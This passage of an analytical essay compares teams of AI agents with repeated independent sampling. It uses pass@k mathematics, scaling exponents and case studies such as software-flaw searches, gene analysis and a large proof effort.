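μ₂ + σ₂√(2 ln(B/c)) > μ₁ + σ₁√(2 ln B)

On Graph Node Classification, single agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, and teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The square-root approximation is too high for small samples, so Wang and colleagues used exact values. On average, the best of 100 normal draws is 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten is 1.54 above. The expected top score is therefore 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8 = 81.7 for the best of 100 agents and 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5 = 92.1 for the best of ten teams. This predicts a gain of 12.7%, compared with a measured gain of 17.0%.

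The teams' average was 26.9 points higher than the individual agents', and a lead of about 16.5 points would have been enough to make up for having a tenth as many samples. The required lead shrinks as the budget grows. If teams and agents have the same standard deviation, teams of ten need an average lead of 1.30 standard deviations with a budget of 20 agents, but 0.73 with a budget of 1,000.

The model correctly predicted whether teams or agents would win on 9 of the 12 tasks, but predicting a win for the teams every time would have been right on 10. The predicted size of the gain could also be far off. For Ad Placement Optimization, the model predicted that teams would score 28% lower, and they scored 0.7% higher. Some failed runs had increased the standard deviation, and a normal curve with a wide spread implies successes as extreme as the failures. The model helps explain why small teams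 can win, but it isn't accurate enough to replace running them.

### When there is something to share

The largest gain came on Carleson Formalization, a task in which agents fill gaps in a large proof written for the proof checker Lean. The average independent agent closed only 3.5% of the gaps. The task closely resembles the staged example because Lean can confirm each new proof, and a teammate can copy it and move on to another gap.

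Rare success isn't enough to make sharing useful. On Kimi-Linear Decode, agents had to carry out a whole computation in a single GPU program, and most runs had no valid program for several hours. Almost every attempt scored zero, so teams had little to share, and independent agents did better than teams. Independent agents also narrowly beat teams on Active Learning, where agents had no official score to consult during the run. On Ad Placement Optimization, ten independent agents came within a few percent of the best score any method reached, so a team had little room to improve.

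The same pattern appeared when Wang and colleagues repeated eight of the tasks with a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Teams of ten led at every budget on three tasks and were level with independent agents on three more. Independent agents led by about a point on Carleson Formalization, where teams of the weaker model had gained most. On Browser Exploit, both methods eventually reached the maximum score. The benefit of teamwork therefore depends on how hard the task is for the model.

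Where the gains are large, a team can also make up for a weaker model. Wang and colleagues compared their teams of Qwen3.8-27B with independent runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at the same cost. When each side could spend the cost of five GPT-5.6 Sol runs, the teams scored higher on four of eight tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher average on most of them, but its results varied little from run to run, so more runs added little.

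### Flat teams and managed teams

On Borden Source Inversion, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while the average flat team scored 76.5. But the managed teams had an orchestrator and lacked the flat teams' forum, so their poor results may be due more to the lost communication than to having a manager.

A different design might work better. *ODSA* (Meng and Zhang, 2026) describes an orchestrator that can ask workers for a new solution, have them combine existing ones, or accept an answer. The orchestrator keeps a record of everything tried so far, while the workers have no memory and so need no forum. Across three models, accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult academic questions, was 4.7 to 18.0 percentage points higher than with a single call, but some or all of this gain could have come from making more attempts.

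Leaders occasionally emerge in flat teams too, but Wang and colleagues found only five runs out of 707 in which one agent gave most of the instructions throughout. In one of them, an agent took charge minutes after a teammate had found a promising region to search. It divided up the remaining options, settled a disagreement with a single test and told each teammate what to submit next. It also told one agent to hold back, and that agent spent about 50 minutes mostly waiting. The team finished fourth of ten teams of the same size, so having a leader gave it no obvious advantage but did not ruin its result.

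In most runs, agents coordinated more loosely, by posting what they had tried and how it scored, including failures. In one run, six of eight teammates submitted a peer's new best solution within ten minutes. Fast copying spreads good results but also draws agents towards one approach, which may partly explain why splitting 100 agents into separate teams worked better than putting them all together.

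### Evolutionary search and shared memory

Evolutionary program search lies between repeated sampling and a team. Systems such as Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve keep a store of programs and their scores. A fixed rule selects some of the better programs for a model's prompt, and the model writes a new version. An evaluator scores the new version, and the search adds it to the store.

Each call to the model can be as short as an independent attempt, with no memory of earlier calls, but it starts from earlier successes. The model doesn't have to choose what to read, which approach to pursue or what to record for others, as a member of a team would. The search needs a way to score partial solutions, but it doesn't need a forum or a model that is good at teamwork.

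In *CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the agents make these decisions themselves. The system gives them a shared folder of past attempts, notes and reusable tools. It also prompts them to record what they have learned and to try a new direction after several attempts without improvement.

Qu and colleagues tested the system on a programming problem from Anthropic, where the goal is to finish a calculation in as few processor cycles as possible. The previous record was 1,363 cycles. All methods used Claude Opus 4.6. The evolutionary system OpenEvolve reached 2,740 cycles after 363 evaluations. A single agent with the new system reached 1,350 after 56 evaluations, and four agents sharing the folder reached 1,103.

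The four agents made 596 evaluations between them, so they had far more chances than the single agent. A fairer comparison is with the best of four agents working separately. Qu and colleagues made this comparison on three tasks and report that the agents that shared results did better on all three.

In the four-agent runs on Anthropic's problem, 66% of the new records came from attempts that started from another agent's program, though these made up only 36% of all attempts. Of these attempts, 17% produced an improvement, compared with 9% of all attempts. Agents presumably chose promising programs to build on, so these figures don't prove that borrowing caused the whole difference.

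Memory also helps an agent that works alone. When Qu and colleagues stopped a single agent from writing notes and tools, its result worsened from 1,350 to 1,601 cycles.

### Whether one long run learns or merely resamples

A lone agent can build on its own earlier results, so over a long run it might gain much of what a team gains. But the best score in a run would rise over time even if the agent learned nothing, because every new try is another chance to get lucky.

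*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) uses Elo ratings to separate learning from luck. These ratings convert the odds of winning into points, with ten-to-one odds equal to a 400-point gap. If one side makes n independent attempts and the other makes m, the best attempt overall is equally likely to be any of them, so the first side wins with odds of n to m. Ten times as many independent attempts therefore always add 400 points, whatever the task or scoring scale. A run that gains more than 400 points from ten times as much computation is using its history well. If it gains less, starting again would work better.

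Liu and colleagues gave four coding agents 100 million tokens per run on 14 open-ended problems. Several gained rating faster than independent sampling at first, but all fell below it by the largest budgets. By contrast, the best human contestants in programming contests lasting 10 to 14 days gained more from each later doubling of their time. Evolutionary search also slowed. On the shape-packing problem, two evolutionary systems led a coding agent early on, but all three were about level after a few million newly processed tokens.

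One explanation is that an agent commits early to an approach and then keeps refining it. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) describes an agent using a DeepSeek model that tried a strong algorithm once, measured it as slow and abandoned it. A version that kept its memory stayed with a weaker method, while a version with its memory erased tried the strong algorithm again, implemented it correctly and overtook the first.

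Restarting too often wastes what an agent has learned. *EdgeBench* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks, with 12 hours per task spent either in one continuous run or in six fresh two-hour runs. The continuous runs scored 43.0 on average, compared with 36.1 for the best of the six short runs on each task.

More recent models also show progress late in a run. *Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 25 tasks in optimising AI software, with 12 or 24 hours per run. In 135 of the 150 runs, the best score improved in the second half. If the tries in a run were unrelated and evenly spread over time, the best would fall in the second half only about half the time. Agents often spend the first part of a run setting up, which would raise that share somewhat, but probably not to the observed 90%.

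These findings are consistent if long runs learn, but at a declining rate. Liu and colleagues tested this by dividing 100 million tokens among different numbers of runs on the shape-packing problem. Three runs did best, 264 Elo points ahead of one long run and 355 ahead of ten short ones. A lead of 264 points corresponds to winning about 82% of comparisons.

Wang and colleagues' measurements on Graph Node Classification help separate the value of a second attempt from the value of sharing. Extending an agent's run from six to 12 hours raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7. A team of two agents scored 57.4 in six hours, but the better of two isolated agents scored 57.6, so the whole gain over a single agent came from having a second attempt. Sharing made a clear difference when ten agents worked for 12 hours. The average team scored 79.0, compared with 69.1 for the best of ten isolated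 agents.

An evaluator who samples isolated agents should therefore choose the length of each run as carefully as the number of runs. Very short runs stop before agents have built on their own discoveries, and very long ones use computation that could have gone to a new run.

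## Dividing work that is too large for one agent

Some jobs, such as a security check of 15 large programs or a literature review covering 2,000 genes, involve far more text than one agent's context can hold, so no single attempt can finish them. If success means finishing the whole job, pass@k is zero for every k, even for a model that would do each piece well. Understanding AI notes that splitting the job among agents could get around the context limit.

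Even with credit for partial work, best-of-n underestimates what agents can do by dividing up a large task, because it counts only the best attempt rather than everything the agents produce together. Suppose a company wants to check 50 codebases for security flaws, and one agent has time to check five. Ten agents that divide up the list cover all 50, while the best of ten separate attempts covers only five.

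### Measuring the combined output

Agents can also pool their results without dividing the work first. If ten isolated agents each pick five of the 50 codebases at random, there is a 35% chance (0.9^10) that no agent picks a given codebase, so together they cover about 33. They would cover only five if they all picked the same ones, as copies of one model might.

An evaluator can estimate pooled output from ordinary repeated sampling. Let q_i be the chance that one run finds item i, such as a particular security flaw. The expected number of items that k independent runs find at least once is

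the sum of 1 − (1 − q_i)^k over all items

This is pass@k applied to each item instead of the whole task, so the usual estimator works, with c as the number of runs that found the item. Someone still has to remove duplicates and false findings, since the pool includes every run's mistakes as well as its correct findings.

A large program is harder to assess than a list of findings, because its parts have to work together. Suppose a program has 20 parts and an agent gets each part right 95% of the time. With one attempt at each part, all 20 are right only 36% of the time. With two attempts at each part and a reliable test for every part, all 20 are right 95% of the time. Even then, parts that pass their own tests may not work together, and sampling them separately can't reveal that.

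How much agents need to communicate depends on how they divide the job. In plain splitting, each agent works on its own piece, and someone collects the results at the end. With specialisation, agents take on different kinds of work, such as planning or looking for one type of flaw, and hand results to one another. Agents may also hold different facts about a single question, which they can then answer only by pooling those facts.

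### A gene study that needed only splitting

OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* (October 2026) describes a project that simply split the work among agents. OpenAI worked with the biotechnology company PerturbAI and the institute Scripps Research on data from mouse brains in which scientists had disrupted particular genes. Nearly 2,000 agents analysed 1,947 gene disruptions across about 7.7 million cells in 32 minutes, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind Finds Mouse-Brain Research Leads in 32 Minutes* (2026).

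Each agent took one disrupted gene, studied how cells had responded and searched the literature for an explanation. The researchers then combined the reports. For example, disrupting DCTN1, a gene linked to a rare Parkinson-like disease, raised the activity of genes that produce cholesterol. The agents connected this to earlier research on how cells transport cholesterol. Researchers still have to test such leads in the laboratory.

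The researchers also gave the work to a single agent. On the largest workload, it cited 11 references, while the distributed agents cited more than 700, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI unleashed thousands of AI agents to study a Parkinson-like disease*. Experts who didn't know which method had produced which report preferred the distributed agents' reports 75% of the time. They compared 20 pairs of reports, favouring the single agent in 16.7% of judgements and calling ties in 8.3%, according to *OpenAI 联合研究机构部署数千个 AI 智能体* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The experts considered novelty, supporting evidence, priority for follow-up and confidence. Their preferences don't show how often the explanations were correct, as the same site cautions in *OpenAI 联手 PerturbAI*.

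Running the single agent many times on the whole workload and pooling its references would have helped show how much of this advantage came from splitting the work and how much from extra computation. At 11 references per run, this sampled baseline would need at least 64 runs to reach 700, and more if the runs cited the same papers. The experts could also have judged the best of those runs instead of a single run.

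An even more useful baseline would be one agent that studies the genes one at a time, with a fresh context for each. The design doesn't require the agent studying one gene to read about another, so this agent should produce similar reports, but much more slowly. *An atlas of transcription factor cooperation*, another biology study, used this kind of baseline. It gave a single agent 50 findings to explain, each in a separate run, with access to the same data as the full system.

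### Anthropic's search for software flaws

In the search that Anthropic described in August 2026, the 45 agents with a shared forum could choose their own work. They all had the same prompt, which asked them to find flaws in 15 open-source projects, and they reviewed one another's findings. The independent agents each searched an assigned section of code. The results with Claude Mythos Preview were:

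| | Coordinating agents | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Tokens per flaw | about 102,000 | about 310,000 |
| Where they searched | anywhere in the projects | assigned core directories |

Pass@k would miss this difference entirely if success meant finding at least one flaw, because both methods succeeded.

The coordinating agents may have been three times as efficient in the table mainly because they could look in easier places, so the table doesn't show that communication made the search more efficient by that much. About half of the flaws they found were outside the core directories to which Anthropic had confined the independent agents. For flaws inside those directories, Anthropic found that the two methods used roughly comparable numbers of tokens per flaw.

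Anthropic could have separated the two explanations by letting 45 isolated agents search anywhere with the same 27 million tokens. Their pooled total might have been nearly as high, or much lower because they all searched the same places.

Anthropic calls the methods largely complementary. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, but those were more than half of what the independent agents found. Using both methods gave 275 flaws, just nine more than the coordinating agents found by themselves. The coordinating agents missed those nine and were still finding new flaws at a roughly constant rate when their search ended, so the search was not exhaustive.

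The coordinating agents also built their own tools and specialised in particular types of flaw. Anthropic expects this kind of specialisation to outperform uncoordinated searching in future. Its experiment shows that agents can specialise without being told to, but it doesn't show how many of the 266 flaws they found because they specialised.

### Rebuilding a database from its manual

Building software is harder to divide among agents than searching for flaws, because one agent's mistake can break another's work. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes how Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had groups of agents rebuild the database program SQLite in the programming language Rust. The agents had SQLite's 835-page manual but no source code, tests, working copy or internet access.

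Planner agents divided the job into smaller and smaller pieces, and worker agents wrote the code. Lin suspects that this arrangement helps mainly by saving context. A planner's context doesn't fill up with details of the code, and a worker's context doesn't have to include the whole design. Lin suggests that single agents lose their way on long jobs because they have to keep both in context.

Cursor graded the finished programs with an SQLite test suite that contains millions of queries with known answers. The agents never knew the suite existed, so they could not tailor their code to it or use it to choose between versions.

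Cursor compared an older and a newer version of its system, using the same models and time limit. After four hours, programs from the newer version passed 73% to 85% of the suite, while those from the older version passed 11% to 77%. In one of the older runs, the agents caused more than 70,000 merge conflicts, which occur when two agents make incompatible changes to the same code. Cursor paused that run before two hours had passed. With the same model, the newer version had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours.

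Several changes reduced the conflicts. Planners settled design questions themselves and recorded the answers in shared documents, and a neutral agent resolved the remaining conflicts. Without such rules, planners in the older run duplicated one another's work and built three separate packages for SQL, the database's query language.

A test suite can miss poor organisation of this kind. With Claude Fable 5 as the planner, both versions eventually passed every test, but the older one needed 64,305 lines of code for the database engine and the newer one 9,908.

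Dividing the work by role also let Cursor use a cheaper model for most of it. A run with GPT-5.5 as both planner and worker cost $10,565, while one with Claude Opus 4.8 as planner and Composer 2.5 as worker cost $1,339 and produced results of similar quality. Sampling Opus 4.8 or Composer 2.5 alone would not have shown how well the two worked together.

The experiment is good evidence that how agents divide a job can matter greatly even when the models stay the same. It doesn't show that the job was too large for one agent, because Lin reports no graded single-agent run for comparison.

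### Work that never reaches the final product

Anthropic had less success when it asked groups of agents to build a fantasy browser game. The agents had 12 hours and shared a forum and a code repository. To change the game, an agent opened a pull request, a proposal that takes effect only when someone merges it into the main code.

In groups of 80, agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and those running on Claude Opus 4.6 opened 980, but only a small share were merged into the game. The pull requests often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. An evaluator who counted all the code these agents wrote would greatly overstate what they built.

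Newer models merged most of their proposals, but Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did so largely by keeping to files they had written themselves. Only Claude Sonnet 5 both merged most of its proposals and did much work on shared files. Every model produced poor games, with confusing interfaces and a speed unsuited to human players. Giving agents fixed roles or appointing one as chief executive made little difference. Anthropic attributes the games' poor quality to the models' poor taste in games. Copies of the same model share this weakness, and dividing the work doesn't remove it.

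Agents can also spend more effort on organising a task than the task itself requires. The Tom's Hardware article *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* describes a test in which 50 agents had three hours to develop a settlement in the building game Minecraft. Four of them spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" to use one piece of bone meal on one block of wheat.

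### Facts that never reach the group

When agents hold different evidence, discussion can add information that no agent has alone. In an example equivalent to one in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's PACE paper, three agents each see one coin toss and have to say whether the number of heads is odd. All three tosses together determine the answer, but even two give no information about it. Sampling an agent that has seen only one toss would therefore give no information about the answer, however many attempts it made.

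This kind of gain requires agents to have different evidence, but that alone is not enough. They also have to share what they know, understand what the others share, and combine it correctly.

Psychologists test this with *hidden-profile* tasks, in which the facts everyone knows favour the wrong choice, while facts known only to individual members point to the right one. Anthropic gave such tasks to groups of four agents, running 400 trials for each model. The agents discussed a decision, such as whom to hire, and then voted between two options. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running on the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time.

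The models could therefore solve the problem, but the groups failed to combine the evidence. Most groups did worse than a coin toss. Tied votes may explain part of this, because only a majority for the right option counted as a success.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found similar failures with an open-weight model on hidden-profile questions with four options. After debate, agents that each had part of the evidence did better than a group of samples with a smaller budget, but worse than random guessing and worse than agents that received messages about unrelated questions. The real messages may therefore have done more harm than good.

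Agents can also trust one another too much. In another Anthropic test, an agent used reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied, to make decisions such as choosing a route. The reports overlapped, so the agent could have identified the liar from contradictions between them. As lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed at about 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Telling agents to be more sceptical would not fix both problems, because it would also make them less likely to believe another agent that has a decisive fact.

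If all the evidence fits in one context, an evaluator can avoid these failures by giving everything to one agent and sampling it repeatedly. Splitting the evidence makes sense when there is too much for one agent, or when the evaluator wants to know how well agents share information.

### Which tasks gain and which lose

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four team designs on six benchmarks. It used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all now well behind the best models. Each team had the same total budget as a single agent, so each member had only a share of it. The table gives average success rates, with the change relative to a single agent in brackets.

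| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team design | Worst team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% (+81%) | about 55% (+57%) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 34.7% (+9%) | about 21% (−35%) |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 66.4% (+6%) | about 56% (−11%) |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 35.0% (+2%) | 27.8% (−19%) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | 51.1% (−2%) | 44.4% (−15%) |
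| PlanCraft (making items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 34.6% (−39%) | 17.0% (−70%) |

The largest gains were in financial analysis, where one agent could study regulation and news while a second studied company filings and a third studied the effects on operations. An orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent had to follow these lines of research one after another and often explored too few of them.

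PlanCraft tasks are short sequences in which each step depends on the one before. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. A team split the recipe lookup, the inventory check and the crafting among three agents, although the lookup took only one step and every agent could already see the inventory. The messages between agents used up budget they needed for the task.

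The result depends on whether agents can work on the pieces at the same time. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the contrast, because Kim and colleagues gave the two benchmarks almost the same complexity score.

One of the four designs joined together the outputs of agents that did not communicate with each other. It was the weakest team design on Finance Agent, but it raised the success rate from 35% to about 55%. Pooling the work of isolated agents therefore achieved most of the best team's gain. The same design did worst of all on PlanCraft, where several incomplete attempts don't add up to a finished item.

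Kim and colleagues also suggest that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. In their statistical model, the estimated effect of adding agents is

0.040 − 0.236 × P

where P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect reaches zero when P is 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%.

This threshold is uncertain. The 95% interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155, which on its own would allow a threshold anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. The second number is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for having only six benchmarks. The threshold is also a poor guide to which tasks will benefit from a team. Single agents scored about 35% on both Finance Agent and Terminal-Bench, but the best team gained 28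 percentage points on Finance Agent and less than one on Terminal-Bench.

Better organisation may also help on tasks where these teams lost. Li, Li and Huang (2026) report in *AutoSwarm* that their system completed more tasks than single agents on three benchmarks, including PlanCraft. The system gives each agent a defined result to deliver, and a reviewer must check that result against set conditions and accept it before dependent work can begin. This doesn't contradict the findings of Kim and colleagues, because AutoSwarm used newer models and some of its advantage over single agents may come from extra computation.

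### Signs that a task can be divided

A task is easy to divide if someone can describe each piece, and check the result, without knowing how the other pieces turned out. The gene reports meet this condition, but a crafting sequence doesn't, because each step changes the materials available for the next. It also helps to ask what the team would lose if it removed an agent or merged its role with another, a check that *AutoSwarm* builds into its planning. In the diorite example, the team would have lost nothing by removing the agents that looked up the recipe and checked the inventory.

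Single-agent runs can also suggest whether a job can be divided among agents. It probably can if different runs complete different parts and their pooled output is much larger than the best run's. If every run gets stuck at the same step, assigning the other steps to more agents won't get the job past it.

An evaluator can also give one agent a smaller version of the job, such as a tenth of it. If the agent does the tenth well but the whole job badly, its size is probably the problem, and splitting the job should help. If the agent does the tenth badly too, the model may lack a skill that every piece requires.

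The effort of combining the pieces matters as much as the effort of producing them. Security flaws can be collected in a list without affecting each other, but parts of a program share files and design decisions. It is therefore worth having agents build and join two neighbouring parts before committing to a larger division.

Once the pieces are clear, repeated sampling becomes useful again. The evaluator can measure pass@k for each piece, add or multiply the results as the job requires, and test the assembled product separately. The estimate applies only to the evaluator's division of the job, and agents may find a better one. In Anthropic's search, an evaluator who had divided up only the core directories would have missed about half of the flaws the coordinating agents found.

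## What happens to speed and quality as teams grow

A larger team can produce a better final result, or the same result sooner. Pass@k doesn't separate these two gains, because evaluators usually measure it at a single time limit. If a team succeeds within six hours and every isolated agent fails, the team may have done something an isolated agent never could, or the isolated agents may have needed more time.

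It helps to record when each run succeeds. Let F(t) be the chance that one run has succeeded by time t. Putting F(t) in place of p in the formula for pass@k gives the chance that at least one of k isolated runs has succeeded by then:

1 − (1 − F(t))^k

Isolated copies save time only if their finishing times vary. If a breakthrough is equally likely at every moment, 100 isolated copies reach their first success 100 times as fast as one copy, on average. But if a job always takes one copy between eight and 12 hours, no number of isolated copies will finish it in six. With a six-hour limit, pass@k is zero for every k, and with a 12-hour limit, pass@1 is already 100%. A team that divides the job and finishes in six hours would therefore seem to have a new ability if the limit is six hours, but no advantage if it is 12.

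Plotting the score against time for each team size separates gains in speed from gains in quality. If the curves eventually meet, the larger team was only faster. If the larger team's curve levels off at a higher score, it also produced better work.

### Anthropic's tests of team size

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 in teams of several sizes, including 10, 30 and 100 agents. Understanding AI reported that 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30 when every team had two hours, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time. The largest improvement came from going from one agent to ten, and adding more agents after that helped much less.

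If every tenfold increase in agents added the same number of points, going from ten to 100 would have helped as much as going from one to ten. Some flattening would occur even without communication, though, because independent attempts also have diminishing returns.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the older Claude Opus 4.8 reports a similar pattern on ProgramBench, where agents receive a compiled program and its documentation and have to write a working copy without the source code. Anthropic compared a single agent with a team of three that could exchange messages and share code. On 166 tasks, the team reached an average score of 0.6 about 1.8 times as fast as the single agent, but used more tokens. The team stayed ahead for most of the run, but both scores levelled off and converged near the end. Stopping the test halfway would therefore have made the team seem to write better programs,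 although its main advantage was reaching the same quality sooner.

Anthropic also tested teams on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find online. A team of five scored 85.4% and a single agent 84.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance, but the team took a fifth of the time. An orchestrator that delegated all the searching scored 88.5%. That lead is less likely to be due to chance, but the orchestrator had no token limit, while the single agent could use at most 10 million, so extra computation may explain some or all of it.

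The fivefold speed-up needs a similar caveat, because each member of the team could use at most 1 million tokens, a tenth of the single agent's limit, so the team had to give up much sooner on questions it couldn't answer. The team was no faster than one agent on the easiest questions, which earlier Claude models had always answered correctly. The median speed-up was about threefold on questions that those models had answered correctly less than half the time. The overall speed-up can be larger than the speed-up on a typical question because slow questions account for most of the average time.

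Anthropic calculated these times by dividing each agent's token counts by fixed reading and writing speeds, then adding the time its tools took. This makes it possible to compare different team designs, but it leaves out delays such as waiting for a free processor, which could matter a great deal to someone running thousands of agents.

### The parallelisation exponent

Economists who study human teams describe the relationship between size and speed with a number called λ (lambda), also known as the "stepping on toes" parameter. A team of N works N^λ times as fast as one person. If λ is 1, doubling the team halves the time. If λ is 0, extra people don't help at all. The total labour needed, compared with one person doing the whole job, is the team's size divided by its speed-up:

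N / N^λ = N^(1 − λ)

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents. According to Understanding AI, Ord considers this very much in line with economists' estimates for human teams. The table applies both ends of Ord's range to teams of different sizes.

| Agents | Speed-up if λ = 0.5 | Total labour if λ = 0.5 | Speed-up if λ = 0.7 | Total labour if λ = 0.7 |
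|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2× | 3.2× | 5× | 2× |
| 100 | 10× | 10× | 25× | 4× |
| 1,000 | 32× | 32× | 126× | 8× |
| 10,000 | 100× | 100× | 631× | 16× |

Halving the time takes a team four times as large if λ is 0.5 and 2.7 times as large if it is 0.7.

We can calculate λ from a measured speed-up as ln(speed-up) / ln(N). For the three-agent ProgramBench team, this gives ln 1.8 / ln 3, or 0.54. For the five-agent BrowseComp team, it gives 0.68 on the hard questions, 0 on the easiest and 1 for the overall average. For the same model, λ can therefore vary widely with the task and how time is measured.

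A λ measured on small teams may not hold for large ones. Suppose 1% of a job has to happen in sequence and agents can share the rest perfectly. Ten agents finish it 9.2 times as fast as one, which gives a λ of 0.96. With 10,000 agents, the speed-up is only 99, because the sequential part alone takes a hundredth of the original time, and λ is 0.5. λ falls even though the agents cooperate as well as before, because the part they can't share is now most of the remaining work. An evaluator who assumed that λ stayed at 0.96 would expect a speed-up of about 7,000.

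On the other hand, λ could rise as developers train agents to work together. It also has no meaning for jobs that a single agent would never finish, however long it ran. For those jobs, any success by a team is a gain in quality.

### The Navier–Stokes run

OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. This is the largest team size any developer has described. The agents worked for 88 hours and, by OpenAI's count, sent 2.7 million messages and wrote 130 billion tokens.

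That is an average of 13 million tokens and 270 messages per agent, or about one message every 20 minutes if every agent worked throughout. The agents wrote about 48,000 tokens for each message they sent, so most of their output was probably their own reasoning and calculations. But a single message can still matter a great deal if it contains the lemma the other agents were missing.

Ord's range gives a rough idea of how much the number of agents might have helped. If it held for this problem and for a team this large, a lone agent would have needed one to six years. A team of 1,000 would have needed 12 to 18 days and used a third to a half of the agent-hours that the team of 10,000 used. These figures are illustrations, since nobody has measured λ for this kind of research or at this scale.

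The run can't show whether the problem required a team, because OpenAI didn't also try the problem with fewer agents or with 10,000 agents that couldn't read one another's messages. If isolated agents had also found a proof, repeated sampling would have been a good stand-in for the team. If they had repeatedly failed with the same number of tokens, that would have suggested that communication mattered.

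Noam Brown, the public face of OpenAI's research on teams of agents, gives most of the credit for the proof to the unreleased model the agents ran on. "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent," he said, according to Understanding AI. The outlet suggests he may mean that a single agent would probably have found the proof eventually, and the team only found it sooner.

Brown has seen far more of these systems than outsiders have and, as a specialist in teams, has little obvious reason to play down their contribution. But the 10% is only Brown's judgement, because there was no comparison run to measure it. It's also unclear how to divide the credit if both the model and the team were necessary. A weaker model might have failed with any number of agents, and the strong model working alone might have been far from a proof after 88 hours.

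### How steeply the returns diminish

The futurist Ramez Naam, in a 2026 guest post on the blog Noahpinion, argues that large teams help agents work faster but do little to help them solve harder problems. Naam distinguishes several ways output can grow with the number of agents. In a linear relationship, twice the agents produce twice the output. Under a power law, doubling the output takes four times as many agents if the exponent is 0.5, and 1,024 times as many if it is 0.1. In a logarithmic relationship, each doubling of the number of agents adds the same amount of output. Growth can be slower still, with each doubling adding less than the one before, and output may eventually stop rising.

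Naam interprets the experiments as showing that performance on hard problems grows logarithmically with team size or more slowly. Extra researchers help much more in some models of AI progress. In one, Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth assume that twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. In another, Alan Chan and colleagues assume that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. In the earlier notation, these assumptions correspond to a λ of 1 and of about 1.4, both well above Ord's range.

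Whether research speed grows as a power law or logarithmically with the number of researchers matters most for the idea that AI systems could improve themselves faster and faster. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers, but the next doubling takes 10% more research than the last. Under a power law with an exponent λ of 0.5, twice as many researchers work 41% faster, which outweighs the extra 10%, so each doubling arrives sooner than the one before. If speed grows logarithmically, each doubling of the workforce adds the same fixed amount of speed, while the research required still rises by 10% each time. The required research eventually grows faster than research speed, and progress slows down.

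Ord's estimate and Naam's argument can therefore lead to opposite predictions about AI research, even though both describe diminishing returns. This is partly because Ord's λ describes how quickly a team completes work, while Naam is mainly concerned with how hard a problem it can solve. AI research includes both kinds of work. Trying 1,000 settings for a training run is easy to divide among agents, but 1,000 agents may not find a new idea about how to train models 1,000 times sooner than one agent would. Naam expects that sustained self-improvement would need repeated breakthroughs of the second kind.

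The case for steep diminishing returns is reasonable for the small teams that researchers have tested. But Naam extends the curves from about 100 agents to a billion, and acknowledges that there is less experimental data than one would want. Average scores are also a poor guide to rare achievements, because solving one famous problem in a set of 1,000 raises a team's average by only a tenth of a percentage point.

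Park and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, are evidence that teams do more than save time, because their teams reached scores that isolated agents did not reach even with generous budgets. These findings fit Naam's evidence if a small team can add new abilities by combining partial results, while most agents after the first ten or so only speed up the work.

### Why members of a large team converge

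Extra agents improve the final result only if they do something the others don't. Copies of one model already tend to produce the same first idea, and communication can make them more alike. In the debate experiment described earlier, all five agents ended up with the same wrong answer about seven times as often as five independent samples did.

Suppose a hard problem has one workable approach, and an agent choosing for itself picks it 2% of the time. If 100 agents all choose for themselves, there is an 87% chance that at least one of them tries it. If only 20 do so and the other 80 join an approach that another agent has already posted, the chance is 33%. If the whole team follows the first agent to post, the chance is 2%.

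Splitting the agents into groups that can't read one another's posts restores some of the variety. If ten teams of ten each follow their own first member, the agents make ten separate choices, and the chance that at least one choice is the workable approach rises from 2% to 18%.

The amount of text a large team produces adds to the pressure to converge, because each member can read only a small part of it. If the messages in the Navier–Stokes run averaged 100 tokens, they totaled 270 million tokens, about 20 times as much as the average agent wrote. If a forum puts the highest-scoring results at the top, thousands of agents will see the same few posts and may all start from them.

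Agents can be right to drop their own idea for a teammate's. If the idea is sound, a team of 100 will finish sooner by working on its details together than by leaving 99 agents on worse ideas. But the team then stops searching for alternatives. This convergence would make larger teams faster without making their final results much better. That pattern appeared in the Opus 5.5 tests, although the tests don't establish its cause.

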